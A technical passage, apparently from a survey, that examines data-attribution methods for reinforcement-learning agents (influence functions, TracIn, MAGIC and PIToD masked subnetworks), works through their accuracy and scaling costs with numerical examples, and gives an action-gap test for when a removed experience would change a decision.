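| RL-IF-full | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

A correlation of 0.2 is weak. The predicted ranks account for only about 4% of the variance in the measured ranks. If predictions and measurements follow a joint normal distribution, a method with this score identifies which of two random subsets has the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

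Some of the weakness may come from the measurements, which remain noisy even after 32 runs. If only a quarter of the variance in the measured effects were real, a perfect method would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.2 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.4. Liu and colleagues do not report this upper limit. The subsets were also large, and first-order estimates are less accurate for large removals. In their other experiments, agents collected 4,096 records per round on these tasks, so if the settings were the same, each subset was as big as a full round's buffer.

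The advantage over TracIn is also uncertain. With three seeds, the differences are about 1.3 standard errors on Ant and 1.8 on HalfCheetah, if we assume the errors are independent.

The sampling part made almost no difference in these tests. Liu and colleagues prove that it stays small relative to the optimization part under certain conditions. One is that the product of the learning rate, the largest curvature of the loss and the number of updates in a round must be below 1. On Ant, the learning rate is 0.0001, the measured curvature is 2,400 and each round has at least 20 updates, so the product is at least 4.8. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the close agreement observed on Ant.

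The results differed in FrozenLake, where Liu and colleagues removed single records, let the agent collect new data and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs. The ordinary correlation with the measured effects was 0.69 for RL-IF-full, 0.46 for RL-IF-opt and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two have standard errors of about 0.16, which is too large to rank them reliably. The learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times as high as in the walking tasks, so removing a record could change the policy, and hence the later data, much more.

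### From PPO to a replay buffer

Hu et al. and Liu et al. studied only PPO, so their results do not measure how accurate these methods would be for a Q-function. The recursion still applies, but three things change.

A PPO agent uses a transition for a few passes within one round, while an agent with a replay buffer keeps sampling a transition until the buffer overwrites it. To estimate the effect of removing that transition, we have to add up the scores of all its uses. The effects of early uses pass through many more later updates than those of recent uses, and the TD error differs from use to use.

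Second, the targets depend on the Q-function. If Δ⁻ is the change in the target network's weights, each update transforms the change in the main network's weights as follows:

Δ ← (I − (α/b)H)Δ + (α/b)BΔ⁻

H and B are the matrices from the influence-function calculation, now summed over one minibatch. H describes the update with its targets held fixed, and B contains the bootstrapping. Whenever the target network receives the current weights, Δ⁻ becomes equal to Δ. The term in B has the same form as PPO's sampling part, with an older copy of the weights affecting the current update, so a similar backward pass works:

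1. Set U to the gradient of the action gap at the final weights and V to zero.
2. Go through the updates in reverse. At each one, record −(α/b)δⱼ(Uᵀ∇Qⱼ) for every transition j in the minibatch.
3. Add (α/b)BᵀU to V, then subtract (α/b)HU from U, using the old U in both.
4. At each point where the target network received new weights, add V to U and reset V to zero.
5. Add up the recorded numbers for each transition.

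In the running example, if the targets are always computed from the latest values, this gives exactly the replay effects of −0.633, +0.033 and +0.317. If the target network had kept its initial zeros, the effect of t2 would have been only −0.333, because t1's target would not have changed.

Third, the sampling part fails for Q-learning. PPO's action probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but a Q-learner usually takes the greedy action with a fixed high probability. Its action probabilities change only when a change in the weights makes a different action greedy, and then they change abruptly. Their derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a first-order method predicts no sampling effect even when removing a transition would lead the agent to different states. The maximum in the target causes a similar problem, as it does for influence functions.

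### Differentiating a whole training run

The same calculation can cover a complete training run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats training as one function from the weights of the training examples to the final prediction, and computes that function's exact derivative by working backwards through every update. It also tracks the optimizer's internal state, so it handles momentum and Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each model parameter.

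They fix the initial weights and the order of the data, as in fixed-log replay, and predict how one particular model would have turned out with different data. When they removed random 1% subsets, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with two billion parameters. The best earlier method scored 0.25 on the classifier, and earlier methods did no better than chance on the language model. At 0.97, the method would order about 93% of random pairs correctly, under the same assumption as before.

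All of these tests used supervised learning, with fixed targets and fixed data. Accuracy fell as the removals grew towards 20% of the data, because the derivative describes only small changes. Ilyas and Engstrom's method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights must not change the derivative sharply. Many standard training programs are not smooth. They work around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the method then misses any effect the data had during those steps.

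Each quantity we want to explain needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training. For a Q-function, that means one pass for each action gap. But each pass covers all the data at once, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that the resulting derivative gives a prediction for every possible subset of the training data.

Longer runs can make the derivative useless. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small language models learning arithmetic. In a run of 30,518 updates, the vector carried backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per update, doubling about every 140 to 170 updates. By the end, 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Limiting the vector's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 subsets per run, neither was distinguishable from chance.

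MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Its LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 over four windows of 100 updates in a larger model. Gradient dot products at a single checkpoint, the simplest form of TracIn, scored close to zero on the same subsets. In the smaller model, MAGIC's score fell to −0.08 over windows of 400 updates with smaller batches. A DQN can make millions of updates, so these methods may reliably estimate a transition's effect over only a short part of its time in the buffer.

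Lee and colleagues also compared the rankings of the same blocks of training text across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings had predicted the effects of retraining well within their own runs, but the correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09. Broad patterns did recur, such as which kinds of arithmetic text had the strongest effects. If Q-networks behave the same way, a traced score could identify the transition that made one agent brake, but another agent trained on the same buffer might brake because of a different transition.

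## Masked subnetworks that leave each experience out

Influence functions and gradient tracing use derivatives to estimate the effect of removing an experience, without changing how the network is trained. Another approach is to train the network so that part of it never updates on a given transition, then compute Q-values using only that part. Hiraoka and colleagues do this in policy iteration with turn-over dropout (PIToD). The results below come from the 2024 version of their paper, which later appeared in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* (2025).

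### Masks and flipped masks

Dropout makes a random part of a network inactive at each training update. Turn-over dropout instead picks a random part for each training example and makes that same part inactive whenever the example is used. For transition i, the mask mᵢ marks active parts with ones and inactive parts with zeros. The flipped mask wᵢ = 1 − mᵢ activates exactly the parts that mᵢ leaves out. Q[mᵢ] and Q[wᵢ] are the Q-functions that use only the parts their masks activate, and π[mᵢ] and π[wᵢ] are the corresponding policies.

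Training goes as follows:

1. Act with the whole policy network, store the transition and give it a random mask.
2. Draw a minibatch. For each transition i in it, compute the target from the reward and the next state, using the target network and the policy with mask mᵢ.
3. Adjust the weights so that Q[mᵢ](s, a) moves towards the target.
4. Adjust the policy so that π[mᵢ] picks actions that Q[mᵢ] rates more highly in state s.
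5. At regular intervals, compute the influence of each stored transition.

The influence is

L(Q[wᵢ], π[wᵢ]) − L(Q, π)

where L is any quantity of interest. The order of subtraction is the same as in the removal effect. To make the difference larger, Hiraoka and colleagues sometimes subtract L(Q[mᵢ], π[mᵢ]) instead.

To explain a decision, we could let L be the action gap. A DQN would need masks only on its Q-function. The score requires no derivatives, so it avoids errors from extrapolating a slope or from a change in the best action. We can also choose the decision after training and score it without training again.

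### Twenty blocks and groups of 5,000

Masking individual weights made the agents learn poorly, so Hiraoka and colleagues built each Q-function and policy from 20 small networks side by side, which we'll call blocks, and masked whole blocks. Each block is active in a mask with probability one half, so a transition trains about ten of the 20. Layer normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, also improved learning.

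*Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which kept 90% of the units active because smaller shares hurt performance. The flipped subnetwork therefore had only 10% of the units.

In the 2024 experiments, the influence of a single transition was negligible, so each group of 5,000 consecutive transitions shared one mask. Each score therefore measures the effect of removing a whole group. If a driving agent had crashed once, the scores could at best identify the group that included the crash, and we would need another method to find the crash within it.

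The masks also change the agent. Hiraoka and colleagues warn that PIToD may not be suitable for explaining what the original algorithm would have learned. We also can't apply PIToD to an agent that has already trained without masks.

### What the proof assumes

Hiraoka and colleagues give a proof that gradients from transition i do not affect its flipped subnetwork. It rests on two assumptions.

An update on transition i does not change the parameters that its mask makes inactive, because an inactive block has no effect on the output and its gradient is therefore zero.

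They point out that this alone is not enough, because other transitions might train the same block on targets that transition i has already changed. They rule this out by assuming that each masked subnetwork depends almost entirely on its own transition and that all the others have negligible influence on it.

This would hold if no two masks shared a block, but random masks share many. For any two groups, about five of the ten blocks that train on one also train on the other. The longest runs produced 300 groups, so each block trained on about 150 of them. A group therefore supplied less than 1% of the stored data that its own blocks trained on, far too little to dominate them.

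Hiraoka and colleagues list overlap between masks as a limitation and chose a dropout rate of one half to minimize it. At that rate, two masks agree on half of the blocks on average, counting blocks that are inactive in both.

### How a removed experience leaks back

To see the effect of the overlap, suppose a Q-function has four blocks, each a table that starts at zero. A Q-value is the average over the active blocks. There is one action, the discount is 0.9, and each update moves the active blocks equally until their average matches the target.

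Blocks 1 and 2 train on a crash in state y, which gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. Blocks 2 and 3 then train on a transition from state x to y with no reward. Their average value for y is −50, so the target for x is −45.

| State | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Whole network | Flipped subnetwork (3 and 4) | Whole network, retrained without the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
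| y | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | −45 | −45 | 0 | −22.5 | −22.5 | 0 |

PIToD gives the correct removal effect of +50 for y, but it gives zero for x, where the true effect is +22.5. Block 3 never trained on the crash itself, but it trained on a target that reflected the crash because block 2 had helped to compute it. The method can therefore miss effects that bootstrapping carries to earlier states.

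A second leak can occur without bootstrapping. Suppose blocks 2 and 3 instead train on another transition from y, one that ends the episode with no reward. Their average is −50 and the target is 0, so the update raises both by 50. Block 2 ends at −50 and block 3 at +50, because block 3 compensates for what block 2 learned from the crash. The value of y is now +25 in the flipped subnetwork and −25 in the whole network. PIToD's estimate of the effect is therefore +50, twice the true effect of +25.

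The proof does not cover this second leak. Its final equations remove the influence of transition i from the target but leave the current estimate unchanged, even though that estimate also comes from shared blocks. One leak can hide an effect and the other can exaggerate it, so we can't correct the scores by assuming they are always too small.

The agent acts with its whole policy network, so a transition also affects the flipped subnetwork by changing the data collected later. Even without the two leaks, PIToD would therefore estimate something closer to a replay effect than to a recollection effect.

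### Interference from other groups

Switching to the flipped subnetwork also changes how much every other group affects the output, because by chance some groups trained most of the blocks in that subnetwork and others trained only a few.

We can estimate the size of this problem with a simple model. Suppose each group contributes to a Q-value in proportion to the share of active blocks that trained on it, and the groups' effects are equal in size but random in sign. Between Q[mᵢ] and Q[wᵢ], the removed group's share falls from 1 to 0, while each other group's share changes by a random amount, typically about 1/√M, where M is the number of blocks. With N other groups, the total interference is about √(N/M) times the effect we want to measure.

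With 299 other groups and 20 blocks, the interference is 3.9 times the effect. Comparing the flipped subnetwork with the whole network gives the same ratio. Averaging over 15 training runs, each with new masks, would reduce the interference to about the size of the effect. A group with an unusually large effect would be easier to detect. If each of a million transitions had its own mask, the ratio would be over 200, so 20 blocks could not isolate the effect of a typical transition.

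Hiraoka and colleagues computed how the scores of different groups correlate across ten training runs. The average correlation tended towards zero as training went on, and did so early for return and Q-value bias. This could mean that the groups have distinct effects, but scores made up mostly of random interference would give the same result.

### Signs on an experience's own loss

The accuracy tests measure self-influence, a transition's influence on its own training loss. For the Q-function, the squared TD error should be larger for Q[wᵢ], which did not train on the transition, than for Q[mᵢ], which did. For the policy, the value that Q[mᵢ] assigns to the policy's chosen action should be lower for π[wᵢ] than for π[mᵢ]. Hiraoka and colleagues counted how often the difference had the expected sign in four walking and hopping tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator.

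| Task | Expected sign, Q-function | Expected sign, policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | over 90% | over 70% |
| Walker2d | over 90% | over 80% |
| Ant | over 90% | over 80% |
| Humanoid | over 90% | over 90% |

They compare these rates with the 50% expected by chance and conclude that PIToD is more accurate than random estimation. The test confirms that the masks have some effect, because a subnetwork usually fits data it was trained on better than data it wasn't. But the test compares two parts of the same trained network, and doesn't compare either with a network retrained without the transition. In the crash example, the self-influence has the correct sign even though PIToD entirely misses the effect on x.

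The test may also favour the expected sign. It computes the target with mᵢ for both subnetworks, so a general disagreement between them can increase the error of Q[wᵢ]. Suppose the TD error of Q[mᵢ] is 1, and Q[wᵢ] is higher by 5 in every state for reasons unrelated to the transition. The TD error of Q[wᵢ] against the shared target is 1 − 5 = −4, so the squared error rises from 1 to 16, which gives the expected sign. If Q[wᵢ] had used its own next-state value, with the experiments' discount of 0.99, its TD error would have been 0.95 and the sign would have been wrong. The policy test has a similar bias because it rates both policies with Q[mᵢ], which was trained together with π[mᵢ].

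The test also uses only the sign of each difference, not its size. Hiraoka and colleagues explain how to read one of their plots using a difference in squared TD error of 200 million as an example. A difference that large would require a TD error of at least 14,000 in the flipped subnetwork, but the test would count it as correct just as it would a difference of 0.1.

In these measurements, older groups had greater self-influence on the Q-function as training went on. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the agents overfit to early experience. Older groups were also used more often. The buffer never filled up, and with uniform sampling over 300 epochs of 5,000 steps, an agent would use the first group about nine times as often as the 150th. In the 2023 version, an agent that performed badly on Humanoid showed a similar pattern. Its dependence on old transitions began to grow after about 100,000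 steps, while two better agents depended more on recent ones.

### Repairing weak agents

Hiraoka and colleagues also used PIToD to improve agents that had learned badly. They computed each group's influence on the return, found the group whose flipped mask gave the highest return, and used the subnetwork under that mask as the new policy. They repaired Q-functions by choosing the flipped mask that gave the lowest bias, defined as the relative difference between the Q-values and the returns the agent earned, summed over an episode.

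The reported results are averages of the two worst of ten trials per task. In Hopper, the return rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. In Humanoid, the Q-value bias fell from about 30 to about 20 late in training. Returns also improved in Walker2d, and bias fell in Ant. The repairs also helped agents with additional dropout and agents that periodically reset their weights.

These improvements are large, but they don't show that the removed data caused the poor performance. By the end of a Hopper run there were 125 groups, so the method could test 125 subnetworks in the simulator and choose the best. Some halves of a weak policy may perform better than the whole for reasons unrelated to any one group. A useful control would be to test 125 random masks that belong to no group and see how well the best one performs, but the 2024 paper doesn't report this test.

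The search took up to three million additional simulator steps, twice as many as the agents used for training in the longest runs. This would be hard to do with a real robot. In Hopper, some of the data that lowered the return included stumbles or falls, which makes the attributions more plausible. But a group of 5,000 Hopper transitions could easily include a fall that didn't cause the group's score.

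### Planted bad experiences

Hiraoka and colleagues also ran an experiment with data they knew in advance to be harmful. Halfway through training on eight simulated control tasks, they gave the agent 5,000 transitions with rewards multiplied by −100. By PIToD's estimates, these transitions strongly influenced the Q-function's training loss in every task except humanoid-run. This was a fairly easy test, because rewards 100 times as large can produce squared errors 10,000 times as large.

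Repairing the Q-functions clearly reduced their bias in six of the eight tasks. However, the PIToD scores unexpectedly indicated that the planted transitions reduced the bias, even though their rewards were false. Other groups began to look harmful after the planted ones were added, and Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that the planted data interfered with learning from the rest.

The second leak could explain both results. Blocks that trained on the false rewards would have pulled the shared estimates far from the truth, and the other blocks would have learned to compensate. Removing the first set of blocks would remove the error but leave the compensation, so the bias could increase. The planted data would then look helpful because the other blocks had adjusted to the error those data caused. The experiment did not test this explanation.

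### The comparison with retraining

The 2024 paper does not compare PIToD's scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining, either in the main text or in the appendices.

We could test a few groups without retraining for every group. For each one we test, we would replay the training log with the same masks and leave that group out. If nothing leaks, the group's flipped subnetwork will be identical in the original run and the replay, apart from small numerical differences. Any larger difference measures the leak directly. The change in the whole network's action gap is the replay effect for that masked agent, and we could compare it with the score that PIToD reported. Repeating this for 20 or 30 groups would show whether the scores rank the groups correctly and are the right size.

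## How the cost grows with the buffer

Retraining without each of 20 or 30 groups takes 20 or 30 training runs, while retraining without each transition takes one run per transition. Each run also gets longer as the buffer grows, so the total work grows with the square of the buffer size. Other methods avoid this, but some need a very large matrix and others have to start again for each decision.

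### Costs by method

In the table, N is the number of stored transitions, and training takes about N updates. D is the number of features, k the typical number of neighbours and T the number of passes of fitted Q-evaluation. P is the number of network weights, K the number of checkpoints, and S the number of passes over the data needed to solve the influence equations. The table leaves out constant factors.

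| Method | Preparation | One removed transition | All N transitions, one decision | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-log replay of a Q-table | none | N updates | N² updates | log and two tables |
| Retraining a network | one reference run | N updates | N² updates | buffer and two networks |
| Linear closed form | ND² operations | D² operations | ND² operations | D² numbers, plus the features |
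| Nearest-neighbour formula | N²T operations | k operations | Nk operations | N² numbers |
| Gaussian process | N³ operations | N operations | N² operations | N² numbers |
| Influence function | SN gradients per decision | one gradient | N gradients | a few times P |
| TracIn | K saved checkpoints | K gradients | KN gradients | KP numbers |
| Backward pass through training | a full training log | same as for all N | one to five training runs | saved weights |
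| Masked subnetworks | one masked training run | one evaluation | N evaluations, or one per group | one mask per transition or group |

The units differ between rows. Updating a Q-table takes a few dozen operations, while updating a network requires a gradient for every transition in the minibatch.

The assumption of N updates comes from Hiraoka and colleagues, who note that a buffer usually gains one transition per training step. This assumption fails once the buffer is full. If an agent makes ten million updates but keeps only the last million transitions, retraining once without each stored transition takes 10¹³ updates. Testing the overwritten transitions as well raises the total to 10¹⁴.

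### One decision or the whole buffer

Retraining without one transition produces a complete new Q-function, so we can measure that transition's effect on any number of decisions with almost no extra computation. Influence functions and backward passes instead score every transition by its effect on one action gap, so each additional decision needs another calculation.

Suppose a backward pass takes four times as long as training. Explaining one decision from a buffer of 10,000 transitions then requires either one backward pass, which takes as long as four training runs, or 10,000 retraining runs. Finding the effects of ten candidate transitions on three decisions requires either ten retraining runs or three backward passes, which take as long as twelve training runs.

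The linear closed form takes little computation for both purposes. With 512 features, once we have stored the leverages and TD errors, ranking a million transitions for another decision takes about 5 × 10⁸ operations.

The nearest-neighbour formula of Gottesman and colleagues takes constant time for each effect, but only after computing the matrix Φ, which holds the weight of every reward in every Q-value. Φ is usually dense even when each transition has few neighbours, because a transition can lead to many others over several steps. To explain one decision, we need only two rows of Φ, one for each action. For the policy's estimated return, we need only the average of the rows where episodes begin. With a million transitions, 50 neighbours and 50 passes, computing a row takes about 2.5 × 10⁹ operations. Storing the positions of the neighbours takes about 200 MB per neighbour matrix.

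Finding the neighbours may then be the slowest step. Comparing every pair of transitions takes 10¹² distance calculations, though an index of nearby states could avoid most of them. The number of neighbours stays at 50 only if we shrink the radius as the buffer grows. With a fixed radius, a transition with 50 neighbours among 10,000 transitions would have about 5,000 among a million.

Gottesman and colleagues save further work by skipping transitions whose neighbourhoods many others lead into, but this shortcut can miss a transition whose influence is above the threshold. They say it cannot, reasoning that influence falls in inverse proportion to the number of these others. Suppose 1,000 transitions lead to a state where only one recorded transition shows what the policy's action does. Every estimate that passes through the state depends on that transition. With a threshold of 5% and a largest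 possible value twice the estimate, the shortcut still skips it, because it skips any transition that 40 or more others lead to.

### Totals at three buffer sizes

The retraining times below assume 0.09 seconds per training step, roughly the speed Hiraoka and colleagues report for a simulated humanoid robot.

| Quantity | N = 10⁴ | N = 10⁵ | N = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without each transition, steps | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
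| Time for those steps | 104 days | 29 years | 2,900 years |
| Linear removal with D = 512, operations | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| One dense N × N matrix, double precision | 0.8 GB | 80 GB | 8 TB |
| TracIn with 10 checkpoints, gradients | 10⁵ | 10⁶ | 10⁷ |

When computation grows with the square of the buffer size, a computer ten times as fast can test a buffer only about three times as large in the same time.

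At 10¹¹ operations per second, linear removal for a million transitions takes under three seconds. Even at the published bound of ND³ operations, it would take about 22 minutes. A million feature vectors of 512 numbers take up about 4 GB, more than the matrix does.

TracIn requires ten million gradients, fewer than the 32 million the agent computes in training (a million updates with minibatches of 32). It uses only each gradient's dot product with a fixed vector, which we can compute as a directional derivative without storing the gradient.

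A backward pass through all the updates needs the weights at each update. For a network with a million weights in single precision, saving them after each of a million updates takes 4 TB. If we instead save every thousandth set and recompute the ones in between when the backward pass reaches them, we need about 8 GB and one extra training run.

### Exhaustive replay of a Q-table

Quadratic growth is much less of a problem when the Q-function is a table. Irfan and colleagues' final driving log has 344,627 updates, so replaying the log once to test each one takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ updates. A compiled program could plausibly do ten million updates per second and finish in a little over three hours. Testing only the 75,614 bad experiences would take about 43 minutes. Starting each replay from a copy of the table saved just before the omitted update would roughly halve these times.

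Testing each update individually would also find single causes that the one-step search of Irfan and colleagues cannot reach, but it would not find all the groups. There are about 6 × 10¹⁰ pairs of updates, and replaying the log without each pair would take about 65 years at the same speed.

### Measured times for neural networks

Hiraoka and colleagues trained their masked agent on Humanoid for 300 epochs of 5,000 steps. Training and scoring together took about 1.4 × 10⁵ seconds, or a day and a half. They estimate that leave-one-out retraining would take more than 4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 460 days. They calculated this by multiplying the masked agent's average time per step by the number of steps required, so an ordinary agent without 20 parallel networks might retrain faster.

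The ratio is nearly 300 because there are 300 groups to leave out, and retraining without one group takes about as long as training the masked agent. Grouping the transitions already divides the retraining work by 5,000. Removing the 1.5 million transitions one at a time would take about 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 6,000 years. The runs are independent, so 300 machines could test all the groups in a day and a half, but testing every transition separately in that time would take 1.5 million machines.

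The comparison also leaves out accuracy. In the simple model of interference described earlier, a masked agent with 20 blocks and 300 groups needs about 60 training runs before the interference falls to half the size of a typical effect. Those runs would take about 97 days, which is only five times faster than retraining once without each group. With more groups, the number of masked runs grows in proportion to the number of retraining runs, so masking stays about five times faster. This calculation doesn't include the other kinds of training noise, which affect both methods.

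The computing time also depends on the type of score. Testing each subnetwork in the simulator takes much longer than computing its loss on stored data, so Hiraoka and colleagues did it only every 50,000 steps. Over 300 epochs, that makes 30 checks, each covering 10 more groups than the last. If they tested every group each time, the total was 10 + 20 + … + 300 = 4,650 evaluations. The number of evaluations grows quadratically with the length of training, while the time spent on masked training grows linearly.

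The measured times for gradient methods come from PPO agents, not Q-learners. In six small tasks, Hu and colleagues computed their scores in 0.11 to 0.25 seconds per round. With harmful records removed, training took 29% to 72% less total time to match ordinary PPO's best performance.

The method of Liu and colleagues, which carries effects through later updates, is slower. Its attribution step took 0.6 to 15.9 seconds per round, or 54% to 96% of the time spent on the training updates. For a language model, they used a simpler approximation of the curvature, and the complete procedure, including retraining on the filtered data, took about 1.5 times as long per step as ordinary training. A PPO agent discards its buffer after each round, so these figures don't measure how computing time grows for an agent that keeps a million transitions.

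### Reusing work as transitions arrive

With a linear Q-function, adding a transition takes one rank-one update of the stored inverse. This changes the leverage of every older transition, but we can correct each one with two dot products. Correcting a million leverages takes about 10⁹ operations, roughly 250 times fewer than recomputing them. If the new transition also changes the greedy action in some next states, each affected target needs its own rank-one update.

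In a nearest-neighbour Q-function, a new transition joins the averages of its neighbours, and the other averages keep the same neighbours. The values still have to converge again, but we can start from the old values, which should already be close to the new ones.

If we keep the Q-table we replayed with one update omitted, we can apply new updates to it as the log grows instead of replaying the whole log again. Doing this for every past update would require N tables, so it makes sense only for a few transitions we want to monitor, such as recorded crashes.

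TracIn's terms from old checkpoints also remain valid, and each new checkpoint adds one term. A backward pass has to start again because it begins at the end of training, which has moved. An influence function also needs a new solution once the weights change, although the old solution is a good starting point. A masked agent's weights already contain the effect of the new training, so we only have to evaluate the subnetworks again.

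Retraining from scratch benefits least from earlier results when the buffer grows. Those results apply only to the old buffer, so the reference agent and every agent trained with one transition left out must be retrained.

### Small effects and noisy training runs

The retraining totals so far are based on one run per transition. We may need many more runs per transition to measure an average effect in a neural network, because two runs differ even when we remove nothing.

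Let σ be the standard deviation of the action gap between training runs, and let e be the average effect of removing one transition. With R independent runs that include the transition and R that leave it out, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/R). To make this half the size of the effect, we need

R = 8σ²/e²

If each transition has about an equal share in the result, its effect should shrink roughly as 1/N, as it does in a plain average. Setting e = c/N for some constant c gives

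R = 8σ²N²/c²

so the number of repeat runs grows with the square of the buffer size. Each run also takes about N steps. The work for one transition therefore grows as N³, and the work for all of them as N⁴.

The earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.5 and an effect of 0.05. If those figures came from a buffer of 10,000 transitions, the totals would grow as follows.

| N | Average effect | Runs of each kind | Steps for one transition | Steps for all transitions |
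|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.05 | 800 | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁵ | 0.005 | 80,000 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 0.0005 | 8 million | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

The 1/N effect and the constant noise are idealised assumptions, and no study appears to have measured how either changes with the size of a Q-learner's buffer. But researchers have run into this problem in experiments, which is why Hiraoka and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both turned to groups of transitions. Even with groups, the PPO tests took 9,600 retraining runs for each walking robot.

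*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) measured the noise in supervised models by comparing leave-one-out scores between runs that differed only in their initial weights, data order or batch size. The average correlations were all below 0.15, and some were below 0.01. If the noise is independent between runs, averaging each score over R runs raises a correlation of ρ to Rρ/(1 + (R − 1)ρ). Raising a correlation of 0.04 to 0.8 would take 96 runs per score.

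*f-INE* includes this noise in its definition of influence, which is how easily one can tell apart the distributions of results with and without an example. By that definition, a transition with a nonzero average effect still has little influence if the effect is tiny compared with the variation between runs.

The N² argument applies only to average effects. For one particular agent, a single replay with the same random choices is still enough, however large the buffer is.

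Paired runs can also avoid this growth. If removing a transition changes training only slightly throughout, the variation between pairs may shrink as 1/N too, so that a larger buffer doesn't require more pairs.

Removing a group of transitions has a larger effect than removing one. If 5,000 transitions all change the action gap in the same direction by the same amount, removing them together reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 25 million. If their effects have random signs, the factor is typically only 5,000.

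### Transitions whose influence does not shrink

A transition's influence on a Q-value often depends on the number of similar transitions, not the size of the buffer. If an agent has tried an action in a state only once, a million transitions recorded elsewhere do not make that record less important for the action's value. If the 6,863 intensive-care transitions studied by Gottesman and colleagues had equal influence, each would have about 0.015%. Their formula gave one transition an influence of 29%, about 2,000 times as much. Irfan and colleagues found that a single bad experience was enough to explain 25 of 47 driving decisions, although the logs contained between 53,667 and 344,627 updates.

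The step size can also keep recent transitions influential. With the step size Irfan and colleagues used, the thousandth update of an entry has a weight of 1.6%, compared with 0.1% in a plain average. With a constant step size of 0.1, the latest update always has a weight of 10%.

High-leverage transitions lose influence as similar data accumulate, but they start with much more of it. Suppose the running example has m transitions that return to s, half of them with a reward of 1, and t3 is still the only exit. Under the policy "always take A", removing t3 raises Q(A) by 5/(1 + 0.1m), which is 4.167 for the original two transitions and 0.455 for a hundred. Removing one of the rewarded transitions from the hundred lowers Q(A) by only 0.050. The effect of removing t3 is about nine times as large, so with the same noise we could detect it with about 1/80 as many runs.

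## When an estimate is good enough to explain a decision

The accuracy an estimate needs depends on what we want to claim. We might claim that a crash ranks among the transitions that most influenced a decision, that removing it changes the action gap by a stated amount, or that without it the agent would have chosen another action. People who ask why an agent acted as it did usually want to know the last of these.

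Estimates can rank transitions correctly even when their sizes are wrong, for example when every estimate is half the true effect. But if each estimate can be wrong by up to e, we can be certain of the order of two transitions only when their estimates differ by more than 2e.

A good rank correlation over the whole buffer is weak support for an explanation, because an explanation relies on only the few top-ranked transitions, where the errors are often largest. In the running example, first-order influence wrongly ranks t2 above t3. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) proves that influence functions can pick the wrong top example even in ordinary linear regression, because they ignore leverage. A top rank also doesn't mean that a transition mattered much, since some transition always ranks first.

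To state the size of an effect, we need an estimate whose error is small compared with the effect. We also have to say whether the figure is a replay or a recollection effect, and whether it describes one agent or an average over training runs.

To tell whether removing an experience changes the decision, we only need the sign of the action gap after the removal. This can require much less accuracy than estimating the gap's size if the gap is far from zero, or much more if it is close to zero.

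### The action-gap test

Let G be the current gap between the chosen action A and an alternative B. Let D be the estimated removal effect on that gap, and let e be a bound on the error of D. The true gap after the removal then lies between G + D − e and G + D + e, which leaves three possibilities:

- If G + D + e is negative, the agent would prefer B.
- If G + D − e is positive, the agent would still prefer A to B.
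- Otherwise the estimate leaves the choice undecided.

The largest error we can tolerate is therefore the distance of G + D from zero. If there are several alternatives, we run the test for each one, and the agent keeps A only if A stays ahead of all of them. Estimating the effect on the gap directly is better than estimating the two Q-values separately and adding their error bounds, because errors the two values share cancel in the gap.

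In the running example, G is 0.783. The table compares the gap that first-order influence predicts with the gap after refitting.

| Removed | Estimate D | Predicted gap G + D | Actual gap | Predicted choice | Actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | +0.069 | 0.853 | 0.859 | A | A |
| t2 | −0.764 | 0.019 | −0.0275 | A | B |
| t3 | +0.694 | 1.478 | 4.950 | A | A |

The estimate for t2 is wrong by only 0.047, about 6% of the true effect. It leaves Q(A) at 0.069, just above Q(B) at 0.05, so it predicts that the agent keeps choosing A, but the agent chooses B after the exact removal. The error would have had to be below 0.019 for the estimate to predict the correct choice. The estimate for t3 is only a sixth of the true effect, but it predicts the correct choice because removing t3 moves the gap between Q(A) and Q(B) away from zero.

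No estimate can determine whether removing t4 would change the agent's choice, because the removal leaves Q(B) at an arbitrary default value. The agent still chooses A if that default is 0, but chooses B if it is 1.

### Finding the error bound

Using a single error bound e can make the test too cautious. The error for t3 is 3.47, and setting e to that value would make the test return "undecided", even though all of that error is in a harmless direction. We can instead use two bounds, one for how far the true effect might lie below D and one for how far it might lie above.

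For a Q-table under a fixed policy, leverage supplies these bounds. It lies between 0 and 1, and the exact effect is D/(1 − h), where h is the leverage. As long as h is below 1, the true effect has the same sign as the estimate and is at least as large. A positive D therefore means that the agent keeps A, and a negative G + D means that it switches. The only unsettled case is a negative D that is not quite large enough to close the gap. The agent then switches if

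h > 1 + D/G

For t2, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.764/0.783 = 0.025. The leverage of t2 is 0.083, which is larger, so the agent switches. If the target included a maximum, we would still have to check the greedy actions in the next states, as described for linear Q-functions.

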